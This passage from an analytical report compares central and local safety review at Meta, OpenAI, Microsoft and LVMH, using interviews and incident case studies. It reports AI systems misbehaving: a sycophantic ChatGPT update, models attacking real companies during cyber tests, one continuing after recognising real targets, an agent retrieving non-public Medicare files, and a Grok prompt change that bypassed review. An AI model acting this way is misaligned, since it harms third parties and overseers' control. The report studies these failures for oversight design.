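Since 2012 Meta has been under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission about its handling of personal information. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that the agreement requires privacy reviews of Meta's products. Human assessors used to carry out nearly all of these reviews, along with checks for harm to children and for the spread of false or toxic content. The assessors had to approve each update before it could go out to billions of users.

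Meta's internal documents from 2025 describe a new process for assessing risks. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the team asks them to. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

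Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. According to the documents, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. These accounts can both be true, because sensitive areas can include low-risk decisions, such as moving a button in an app for teenagers.

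The 90% figure may also be reasonable. Microsoft has only about 18% as many Sensitive Uses cases as generative AI cases, and Meta's reviews probably include many smaller changes. The difficulty is that the software classifies projects as low-risk based mostly on information from the product team.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He left before the new system existed, so his account is evidence about earlier systems. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people kept checking it.

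Protti describes a larger role for people in his 2026 account. In most cases, he writes, AI does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the newest and most serious problems. AI also fills in forms, finds applicable requirements and checks product proposals and code for faults. He says the results are clear, but gives no error rate and no longer mentions what share of reviews Meta has automated.

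"Double-checking" could mean anything from a brief look to a detailed review. Protti puts the total at tens of thousands of reviews a year. If there are 30,000 and software decides 27,000 of them, spending ten minutes checking each of those decisions would take experts 4,500 hours, which is less than a year's work for three people. Spending half a day on each would take more than 60 people.

Audits have the same problem. Suppose one in a thousand automated approvals is a serious mistake, or 27 a year. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, auditors would have to examine about 2,800 randomly chosen approvals closely enough to recognise a mistake. That is nearly as many as the 3,000 projects that would get a human review. Meta could find mistakes with less work by auditing more of the projects that involve children or health, but it would then learn little about the rest.

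The software's answers may also influence the experts who check its completed forms. The breast-screening studies found mixed evidence of this effect. Meta could test for it by giving some experts blank forms.

### Whether automated review is central or local

Automation makes some of the five rights more central and others more local. Setting standards becomes more central, because one set of rules applies to every product and headquarters can change it everywhere on the same day. Finding the facts becomes more local, because the product team describes its own product and there may be no assessor to question the description. Approval is formally central, but the product team has a lot of real authority because its answers largely determine what the software decides.

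Review of many products is therefore best described as neither centralised nor decentralised, because headquarters wrote the rules without knowing about the product, and the people who do know about it don't judge whether the rules are good enough. A human assessor who reads the robot team's file may ask how workers clear a jam, even if no form told her to. Software that only compares answers with rules will cover only the questions its designers thought of. A more capable AI reviewer could generate its own questions, but it would still have to rely on what the team knew and was willing to disclose.

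Automated review should be consistent, unlike the hospital boards that disagreed about consent, but it increases the risk of the same mistake affecting many products. If a badly written rule treats all voice recordings as harmless, the software will apply it to every product that makes them, while some human assessors would probably have objected. Product teams may also learn which answers lead to a slow manual review and start describing their projects in ways that avoid it.

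Automation is more reliable when it can check the product itself instead of the team's description of it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, questionnaire answers are soft information and code is hard information. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta software that places privacy controls at the point where data is accessed, because a privacy requirement has to hold as data moves through many systems. Such a control could stop Ardley's toy from sending children's recordings to the advertising department, whatever the toy team had written on its form, but it couldn't detect whether a child was becoming too attached to the toy.

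According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union. The same feature could therefore get an instant decision for Americans and a more careful review for Europeans, probably because European law is stricter.

### Reporting lines at OpenAI

The recent evidence on OpenAI concerns reporting lines. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, citing Wired). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

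Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Chen's reason, which was to give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Google's reliability engineers joined important projects early for a similar reason.

But reviewers who depend on the people they review may challenge them very little, as happened with NASA's safety staff before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The reporting line alone doesn't show which comparison fits OpenAI better. It would help to know whether the pay and promotion of safety staff depend on release dates, and whether they can take an objection to someone above the head of research.

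A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. The company said the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Neither side disputes that separate senior staff are now responsible for separate areas of risk.

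This division is still centralised, because each specialist deals with one hazard wherever it appears in the company. It makes sense for a shared model, since few people are expert in both pathogens and computer attacks. But some hazards belong to two specialists. For example, an agent might break into other companies' computers to get more processing power for improving itself. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the hazards together. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain does, but she will have less time to study such combinations than a team would.

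Specialists in catastrophic risks also cover only some of the ways OpenAI's products can hurt people. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of its announcements, includes new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026 and a model for cybersecurity work six days later. Those products differ about as much as Ardley's toy and coding agent, and an expert on computer attacks has no special insight into how a product might harm a lonely 14-year-old.

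The same list includes Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". Such a tool could make it easier to stop a system, but someone must still have the authority to stop it and be willing to do so when the product is making money.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 major OpenAI launches before leaving the company in October, doubted that better organisation would be enough. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". In effect, the practice relies less on approval before release and more on intervening afterwards. Robinson wanted AI laboratories to copy nuclear power plants and airports, where several layers of protection prevent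 one person's error from causing a disaster.

Robinson's view deserves some weight because he saw many launches, but news reports disagree about his seniority. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team but mainly describes his work on transparency, and OpenAI had named Jain as its head of safety two months earlier. He may have known more about what OpenAI told the public than about individual release decisions.

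### Outside assessors and outside rules

In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would examine its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Organisation | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
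| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards. All four assignments are about models and how OpenAI trains, tests or monitors them, rather than a particular product and its users. The assessors' work will be very useful if they find a fault that every product shares, but they are unlikely to learn how people use a particular product, such as how teenagers use the chatbot at night.

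The assessors can see models, source code and training data, and OpenAI expects to publish reports from the scheme. ITPro mentions no power to block a release. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reproduces a radio report, describes limits on whom the assessors can talk to. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

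OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restrictions could still matter a great deal, because assessors may miss informal knowledge like that behind the hospital board chair's "turkey list".

Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, but the dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns with outsiders, even through the approved route.

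OpenAI linked the scheme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September 2026 with five other companies, including Google and Meta. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board.

The AI companies' committees look similar to the arrangement Boeing adopted after the 737 MAX crashes. That arrangement did little to reduce false sign-offs. The committees might do better, but the accord does not specify whether headquarters or a product line approves each release.

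In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its AI for federal review, and the US government was pressing it to do so, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta signed the accord soon afterwards, which may mean that its position has changed.

Some legal duties apply to a model regardless of which product uses it. Microsoft published a description of its image generator MAI-Image-1 and a summary of the model's training data, following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Headquarters, or the laboratory that trained the model, is the obvious place to prepare such documents. Other duties depend on what a product does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect their users from harmful content, so it applies to Instagram but not to every product that uses the same AI model.

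A company with unrelated products has to track many laws. Microsoft has analysed more than 100, some in force and some only proposed, and tries to turn them into shared internal rules. Protti wants AI to do much of this monitoring at Meta. One central list saves each product line from doing the same legal research. But if the central office misreads a law, the mistake will appear in every product's instructions.

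### What the companies do not publish

None of the four companies publishes its rate of false passes or false blocks, though the rate of false blocks would interest their own product teams as much as the public. They publish counts of reviews, exercises, operations and training sessions, all of which measure effort. A rise in red-team operations from one year to the next could mean better protection or only more products.

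Several other missing figures would be easier to collect. A company could report how many releases its reviewers had refused or delayed, how many exceptions it had granted, and how often headquarters had overruled a product line. If a central office reviews 450 sensitive cases and refuses none, its early advice may have fixed every problem, or it may approve everything automatically. Readers couldn't tell which from the number of refusals, but they might be able to from the reviewers' notes on a few dozen cases.

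Microsoft comes closest to having useful numbers on failures. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions about possible problems, and more than 600 became AI safety or security cases. The centre classed 28% of these cases as not a vulnerability and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and it couldn't reproduce another 4.5%. That leaves about 360 that were probably real. Many were information leaks or other security faults, and about 80, or 13% of all the cases, fell under "AI-derived harm".

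Microsoft could trace each of the 360 back to the product's original review to check whether the product was sorted into the right review route, whether a reviewer considered the hazard and, if so, why the product passed. The company is already building tools that combine risk assessments, test results and incident data, so much of the information should be in one place.

The result would understate false passes, because it would include only faults that somebody noticed and reported. It might also include faults that a reviewer knew about and reasonably judged too small to delay the release. Even so, it could show whether the failures came mostly from the cases that headquarters examined closely or from the thousands that it left to the product teams.

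## Interviews and surveys inside companies that build AI

The large AI developers publish almost nothing about disagreements between their reviewers and their product teams, so researchers have interviewed staff instead, usually promising them anonymity. Interviews can show how people experience a review structure, such as whether a team knows which rules apply to it or whether anyone listens to the reviewer. Interviewers rarely examine the products, so they can't tell whether the structure makes the products safer.

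Most of these studies concern "responsible AI", the usual corporate name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. This work covers more than safety review, but in both cases companies have to choose who makes the decisions.

### One charter for 75 subsidiaries

The luxury goods group LVMH has 75 subsidiaries in about a dozen sectors, according to *Translating Centralized AI Principles Into Localized Practice* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Each subsidiary runs its own data systems and decides which AI to build and use. LVMH's headquarters issued a charter with principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. The charter formally applied to every subsidiary, but in 2024 headquarters was still working out how to check whether they complied.

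That year LVMH asked Stanford researchers to look at how the charter was working. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which ran from June 2024 to May 2025. LVMH chose the AI systems, favouring heavily used or high-risk ones, such as systems for product recommendations, sales forecasts and targeted advertising. The researchers assessed them on nine dimensions, including privacy, reliability and accountability.

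The researchers relied on interviews at first. Midway through, they began collecting written answers and interviewing people only to clarify them, which let more staff take part. Stanford HAI counts more than 50 interviews, including the written ones. The researchers also read internal policies and project files but had no access to code or system data, so the company's own documents were their only check on what people told them. They do not make clear how many subsidiaries they examined. They refer to more than 50 business units in their conclusion but only to selected ones in their methods section.

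The first of the four findings is that subsidiaries interpreted the group's rules in their own ways. Much of the guidance was advisory, and its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone at the subsidiary actively promoted it. Headquarters therefore had a limited view of the total risk.

Second, teams found it hard to put principles into practice. Headquarters had built tools for measuring fairness and explaining a model's results, but teams often didn't know which measure mattered for their product. Some subsidiaries tested for fairness, while others looked only at performance. Hayek's case for local knowledge doesn't help much here, because the teams lacked general expertise.

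Practice also varied by region and function. Countries have different rules on consent, and teams working on marketing, forecasting and customer service accepted different levels of risk. Some of this variation is legitimate, but the study doesn't separate what local law required from what a team had neglected.

The last finding is that accountability was unclear. Strategy, risk, legal and engineering staff in different subsidiaries each had part of the responsibility. There was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and a subsidiary could handle an incident without telling the others. Ardley had the same problem when its toy team reported a prompt injection to headquarters but not to the coding team.

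LVMH is less decentralised than this suggests, because headquarters had co-developed more than half of the AI systems that its subsidiaries used. Headquarters could therefore review those systems once for the whole group, although a mistake in that review could affect every subsidiary using the system.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a framework with three layers.

| Layer | Who runs it | Main contents |
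|---|---|---|
| Shared foundation | Headquarters | Charter, standard documents, a checklist for spotting high-risk uses, minimum legal rules, defined roles |
| Advice and tools | Headquarters | Testing software, training, simple reporting, a channel for complaints about shared systems |
| Local implementation | Subsidiaries | Applying the tools, monitoring, self-assessment, reporting incidents |

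This is roughly a hub-and-spoke model with a weak hub. The researchers want headquarters to "prioritize visibility over control", which means it should know where the group uses AI and who evaluates it, but prescribe little of the process. That seems sensible for a system that recommends handbags. But the framework doesn't specify who may stop a high-risk product or what happens to a subsidiary that ignores the minimum rules, and those gaps would matter more for Ardley's robot.

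The study did not test the proposal. Five of its nine authors work for LVMH, and the company belongs to the affiliates programme that supported the research. These ties probably make the criticisms more credible, since company staff co-wrote an unflattering account of their own oversight. They are also a reason for more caution about the proposal, which leaves the subsidiaries' independence largely intact.

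LVMH's subsidiaries also have more in common than Ardley's product lines. The subsidiaries sell different goods, but they mostly use the AI systems in the study for sales. If one charter produced this much variation among fairly similar uses, Ardley should expect more variation across its product lines.

### Twelve experts on a central team

Many experts also favour a mixture of central and local control. For *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 12 experts whether one function, rather than many functions and business units, should manage responsible AI. Half agreed or strongly agreed. According to the article, 11 of the 12 wanted both central and local management, but its chart shows only that 92% mentioned central management in their comments.

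David Hardoon, who runs Aboitiz Data Innovation, gave perhaps the best case for a central function, arguing that it allows common standards, economies of scale and lower coordination costs. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, who neither agreed nor disagreed, said that engineering, security and legal staff each handle part of the work, so somebody has to see how the parts fit together.

Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralising the work. She argued that a central office puts every project through the same procedure, which is a disadvantage when a project is complex, and that giving the work to the units lets each do what it knows best. Her argument applies strongly to unrelated products, because a procedure that suits a chatbot may miss a robot's main hazards.

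The split is hard to interpret because "management" could include all five decision rights. Hardoon strongly agreed with the statement, yet he wants each function to implement the rules itself. Asking who should be able to stop a release would have revealed more. Two of the panellists who argued for a central team, Linda Leopold of H&M and Triveni Gandhi of Dataiku, lead responsible AI at their companies. They know the work well, but they also have an interest in it being seen as important.

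MIT Sloan Management Review warns that a central team needs clearly defined decision rights, or it will have responsibility without authority. It adds that a team covering every use of AI in the company may become a bottleneck, while one covering only recognised AI projects may miss risks elsewhere.

### Reviewers who have to persuade

Older interviews suggest what it is like to have responsibility without authority. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews held in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it outside their official jobs. One described running into the question "Whose job is this?" A volunteer who had noticed ethical problems said that more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny.

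Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially bad publicity. Some staff got their colleagues' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. A few organisations had ways to escalate concerns, internal review boards, or specialists inside product groups. Most interviewees hoped their companies would eventually require a review before releasing any new feature.

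Rakova and colleagues recruited people through recommendations from other interviewees, so their sample probably overrepresents people who know and agree with each other. They then presented early results at a workshop, where several groups wanted many people, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled.

Such a veto could protect the public from a headquarters that is too eager to sell, but it could also block many safe products. If five people at Ardley each had a veto, and each independently rejected 10% of safe products by mistake, together they would block 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵). People would probably use an emergency veto less often, but the workshop's version still has much greater drawbacks than the sailor's right to halt flights on an aircraft carrier, because the sailor's halt is temporary.

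For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money for a project and were under pressure to launch it. Ethics staff usually couldn't order changes, so they had to persuade people to make them. One of them, called Kate in the paper, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

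Persuasion takes time and depends on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations disrupted. One intern had three bosses in three months. Staff also worked more closely with teams that welcomed them, and sometimes gave up on the others. If uncooperative teams tend to be careless, the riskiest products may have received the least attention.

Many teams asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Others asked for a target score, such as 80% or 85% on a fairness test, and the ethics staff often had no good answer. LVMH's teams had similar difficulty choosing measures.

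Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, and he defended local review. "It's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products," he said. He said that each team had its own standards, and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. He is right about the workload, as the calculations for Ardley showed. But problems would also rarely surface if nobody looked for them. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

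The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI or AI ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Reviewers can't influence managers who haven't heard of them, though six people are too few to generalise from.

A small minority of interviewees described a more formal process, in which each product had an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Microsoft's combination of champions and central review works similarly. The interviewees mostly liked these arrangements. They had mixed feelings about checklists, which don't fix anything by themselves but can bring a product to an expert's attention.

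Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the sample in either direction. Frustrated employees may be more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are, but those who have seen the most serious problems may be the most afraid to talk, which would make companies look better.

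Even a perfect sample would not show how often the reviewers were right. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. Some of those recommendations may have been bad. To find out, researchers would need to follow the disputed products after launch.

### Harm as another team's job

Developers may also believe that preventing harm is somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Modern software consists of modules, parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside, which lets many people build one large system. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought someone earlier or later in the supply chain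 should deal with it.

One engineer had built a machine translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because others had built it. He also didn't think it was his job to correct biased translations, since the demo was not a finished product. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and said the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the system.

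Further along the chain, a technical leader at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients said that programme managers acted as a "buffer" between engineers and users. He liked this and wanted even less contact with customers. This division of work was efficient, but engineers who never meet users are unlikely to learn anything like the night shift's habits.

Widder and Nafus mostly studied supply chains that ran through several organisations. The problem should be easier to solve inside one company, because management can order two teams to cooperate. It could still arise when one team hands a model to another, as between Google's model and product forums.

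Later work has repeated this concern. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the same interviews as evidence that modular work can spread responsibility too thinly. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions that prevent accountability for AI, including the sharing of responsibility between teams or levels of one organisation. The LVMH study is a better check on the older interviews because it uses new evidence. It confirms that unclear roles were still a problem in 2024, even at a company with a charter and central tools, whereas many of Rakova's interviewees had worked alone. But the study covers only one luxury group, so it can't show whether AI companies in general have improved.

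Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, suggests that companies could state more clearly who is responsible for which task, improve the interfaces between modules and between their makers, or stop building systems from chains of modules. The last option would be very expensive for Ardley, whose whole business depends on reusing one model.

The first two are compatible. With each new version of the model, Ardley's central testers could give every product line a list of the weaknesses they had found but not fixed. Each line would have to state in writing which of these could matter for its product and what it had done about them. The list would help only if somebody on the robot team read that the model sometimes obeys words in an image and realised that this could matter on the night shift.

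## AI product incidents and what they show about review

Interviews rarely show which problems a review let through. When a product fails in public, outsiders can at least see the fault, and the company sometimes explains how its reviewers missed it. The failure may lie in the standard, the check that applies it, the process for escalating warnings, or the final decision. Adding reviewers at headquarters or in the product lines would help with only some of these failures.

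The table covers five incidents from 2025 and 2026. The last two columns are judgements, because nobody can rerun an incident under another design.

| Incident | Design in force | Point of failure | Would more central review have caught it? | Would more local review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules let chatbots flirt with children | Central standard, approved by several departments | The standard | Probably not, since central staff had approved it | Possibly, if local staff could challenge the standard |
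| An OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users | One review process for every update | The final decision, and a missing test | Possibly, if the reviewers did not depend on the launch | Probably, if testers could halt a launch |
| xAI's chatbot Grok brought up South African politics unasked | Compulsory review of changes to its instructions | Enforcement of the check | Probably, if software refused unapproved changes | Possibly, if someone watched the live answers |
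| Meta and Google models broke into real companies during tests | Testing by an outside firm | The check on the test set-up | Probably | Possibly, if product lines used different firms |
| An OpenAI agent took non-public Medicare files | Internal training, before any release review | Monitoring, then notification | Probably the breach, but not the later delay | Possibly both, if staff could notify outsiders themselves |

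### A faulty standard at Meta

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's rules for its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should accept when they built and trained the chatbots. According to the Reuters story, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2025), the document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Yet it allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

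Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. PC Gamer quotes Meta's explanation that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". If that is true, two of Meta's central documents contradicted each other, and a contractor judging a chatbot's answers would probably have followed the one with worked examples.

Three departments working independently should rarely miss the same fault. With the 20% error rate from the Ardley calculations, all three would miss a given bad example only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the draft contained 50 bad examples, though, there would be a 33% chance that at least one got through, so a single bad example could have been an ordinary oversight. But in a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office pointed out that the document repeatedly used examples of chatbots talking to children, and the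 Global News reprint lists other bad rules, including one that let chatbots help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It seems more likely that each department relied on the others, or that they read these passages and accepted them.

Another approval at headquarters would not have helped, because it would only have added one more reader of the same text. Routine checking by the product teams would not have helped either, because a reviewer who checks answers against a faulty rule will pass faulty answers, however careful she is. Someone on the Instagram team who knew how teenagers used the app might have objected to the rule itself, but she would have needed a way to challenge it and someone obliged to reply.

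One advantage of Meta's central standard was that the company could correct it for all three apps at once. If each app had written its own rules, one set might have been much better, but a journalist would have had to find each of the others separately to expose them.

### Doubts and good numbers at OpenAI

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

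Before each launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. It also ran safety tests, mostly aimed at malicious users, that could block a launch. Expert testers talked to the model, and a small group of ordinary users tried it. The automatic tests looked good and the users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI launched the update because the users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

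The standard was sound in this case, because OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged flattery, but no launch test measured flattery. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Each training change had seemed harmless on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. This is a good example of Perrow's complex interaction.

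The positive user trial was weak evidence, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose 5% of updates are too flattering, and trial users like 90% of these and 80% of the sound ones. Testers feel uneasy about half of the flattering updates and 10% of the sound ones. A good trial result then raises the probability that an update is too flattering from 5% to 5.6%. If the testers are also uneasy, it rises to 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI should not have let the trial outweigh the testers' doubts. At 23%, delay is the better choice if releasing a flattering update is more than about 3.4 times as bad as holding back a sound one.

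An independent office at headquarters might have insisted on that delay, since nobody there would have been waiting for the launch. It might also have done worse than the product team, because people who have not used a model themselves have to rely on the measurements, which were misleading in this case.

The case for local power is stronger. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a tester who halted 10% of sound updates would have caused a false alarm roughly once every two years. A veto over the thousands of small changes at a company like Meta would cause far more. OpenAI chose a milder reform, promising to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even if the measurements looked good. The same people could still make the final decision, but they would have to give the testers' views more weight.

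OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. A quick reversal limits the damage from a false pass, but an impulsive decision a user made that weekend may have been harder to reverse.

### A check that somebody bypassed at xAI

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed these instructions, and Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player or a picture of a dog.

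The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to the company statement quoted by IT-Online. xAI said this broke its policies and that its review process for such changes "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). The company therefore had a suitable rule and review process, but somebody could release a change to the public without review.

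This was also the second such failure in three months. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts that in February xAI admitted Grok had been instructed not to name Musk or Donald Trump as sources of misinformation, and blamed an employee who used to work at OpenAI. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night.

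More reviewers would not have helped if the person making the change could skip the review. Software that refuses any change without a second person's approval would probably have prevented the problem. It makes sense for headquarters to control this, because the same software can protect every product. A local team watching the live answers might also have noticed the problem within minutes, and a New York Times journalist documented it the same day.

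However, a lock controlled by headquarters doesn't protect users from harmful changes that headquarters makes itself. The Decoder suspects that xAI steers Grok towards Musk's opinions, though it doesn't establish who made the May change. If senior people had wanted the change, only someone they couldn't overrule could have stopped it. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders object, but only to what the instructions contain. The Decoder cites tests from April in which Grok still avoided repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed.

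The xAI and GPT-4o cases also show the risk of triaging changes by size. xAI's few sentences of instructions look like a minor edit, and OpenAI did not announce its update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Ardley would probably send both down the light route if it triaged this way. It would be safer to sort changes by how many people they could reach and whether they could affect every conversation.

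### One testing firm, several break-ins

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests whether AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. In 2026 several developers gave it models to test in attacks on simulated companies. The developers and Irregular intended to run the tests offline, but a set-up mistake left them connected to the internet, and some models attacked real organisations.

Meta said that one of its models had broken into an outside service, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies, one of which had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular confirmed that these break-ins and others disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta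 in disclosing AI hacks*.

This is the same kind of shared mistake as in the Ardley calculations, except that it affected several companies. If each of the four developers had built its own test system, with an independent 5% chance of leaving it connected, all four would have made the mistake about once in 160,000 attempts. With one common supplier, the chance is one in 20, so being separate companies gives the developers no extra protection against this mistake.

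Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were a failure to manage a supplier, not four companies losing control of their models. That is a fair description of the cause, but the models did not all react to the open connection in the same way. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, whereas Claude continued even after recognising that it had reached real companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If both accounts are right, some of the risk came from the models, and fixing the test system would not remove it.

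Anthropic attributed the incident to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Each side may have assumed that the other had checked the connection, much as the engineers described by Widder and Nafus expected someone else in the supply chain to prevent harm. A central office that buys such tests could require its own staff to confirm that the system is isolated before every run and to read the records soon afterwards. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and decides when to stop.

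Letting each team hire its own tester also has some merit. If Ardley's coding and robot teams used different testers, one tester's mistake would be less likely to affect both. But every product line would have to learn how to check a simulated network, which the toy team probably wouldn't know how to do. Headquarters could get much of the same benefit by hiring two firms and having each inspect the other's set-up.

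### The Medicare breach and the delay in reporting it

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an AI agent a research question about government spending on skin medicines in Victoria, Australia. The agent was supposed to use published figures, but it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

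The model was experimental and for internal use only. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Approval before release could not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI was not releasing the model. The Irregular tests raise a similar problem, since they were part of safety review. Once a model can act on the internet, a company needs someone to approve and monitor the model's training and testing as well as its release.

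OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed its records after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July. The dates below come mainly from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are in Australian time, which is why some reports date the breach to 18 June.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
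| OpenAI has not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The email waits in the agency's inbox | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The warning reaches the prime minister's office | 15 to about 19 September | About 4 days |

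OpenAI accounts for 83 of the roughly 92 days. During the first stage, its computers already held a record of what the agent had done, but the later search covered "billions" of runs, too many for people to read. This is Aghion and Tirole's overload on a very large scale. Only software could sort so many runs, and people would then have to examine the ones it selected.

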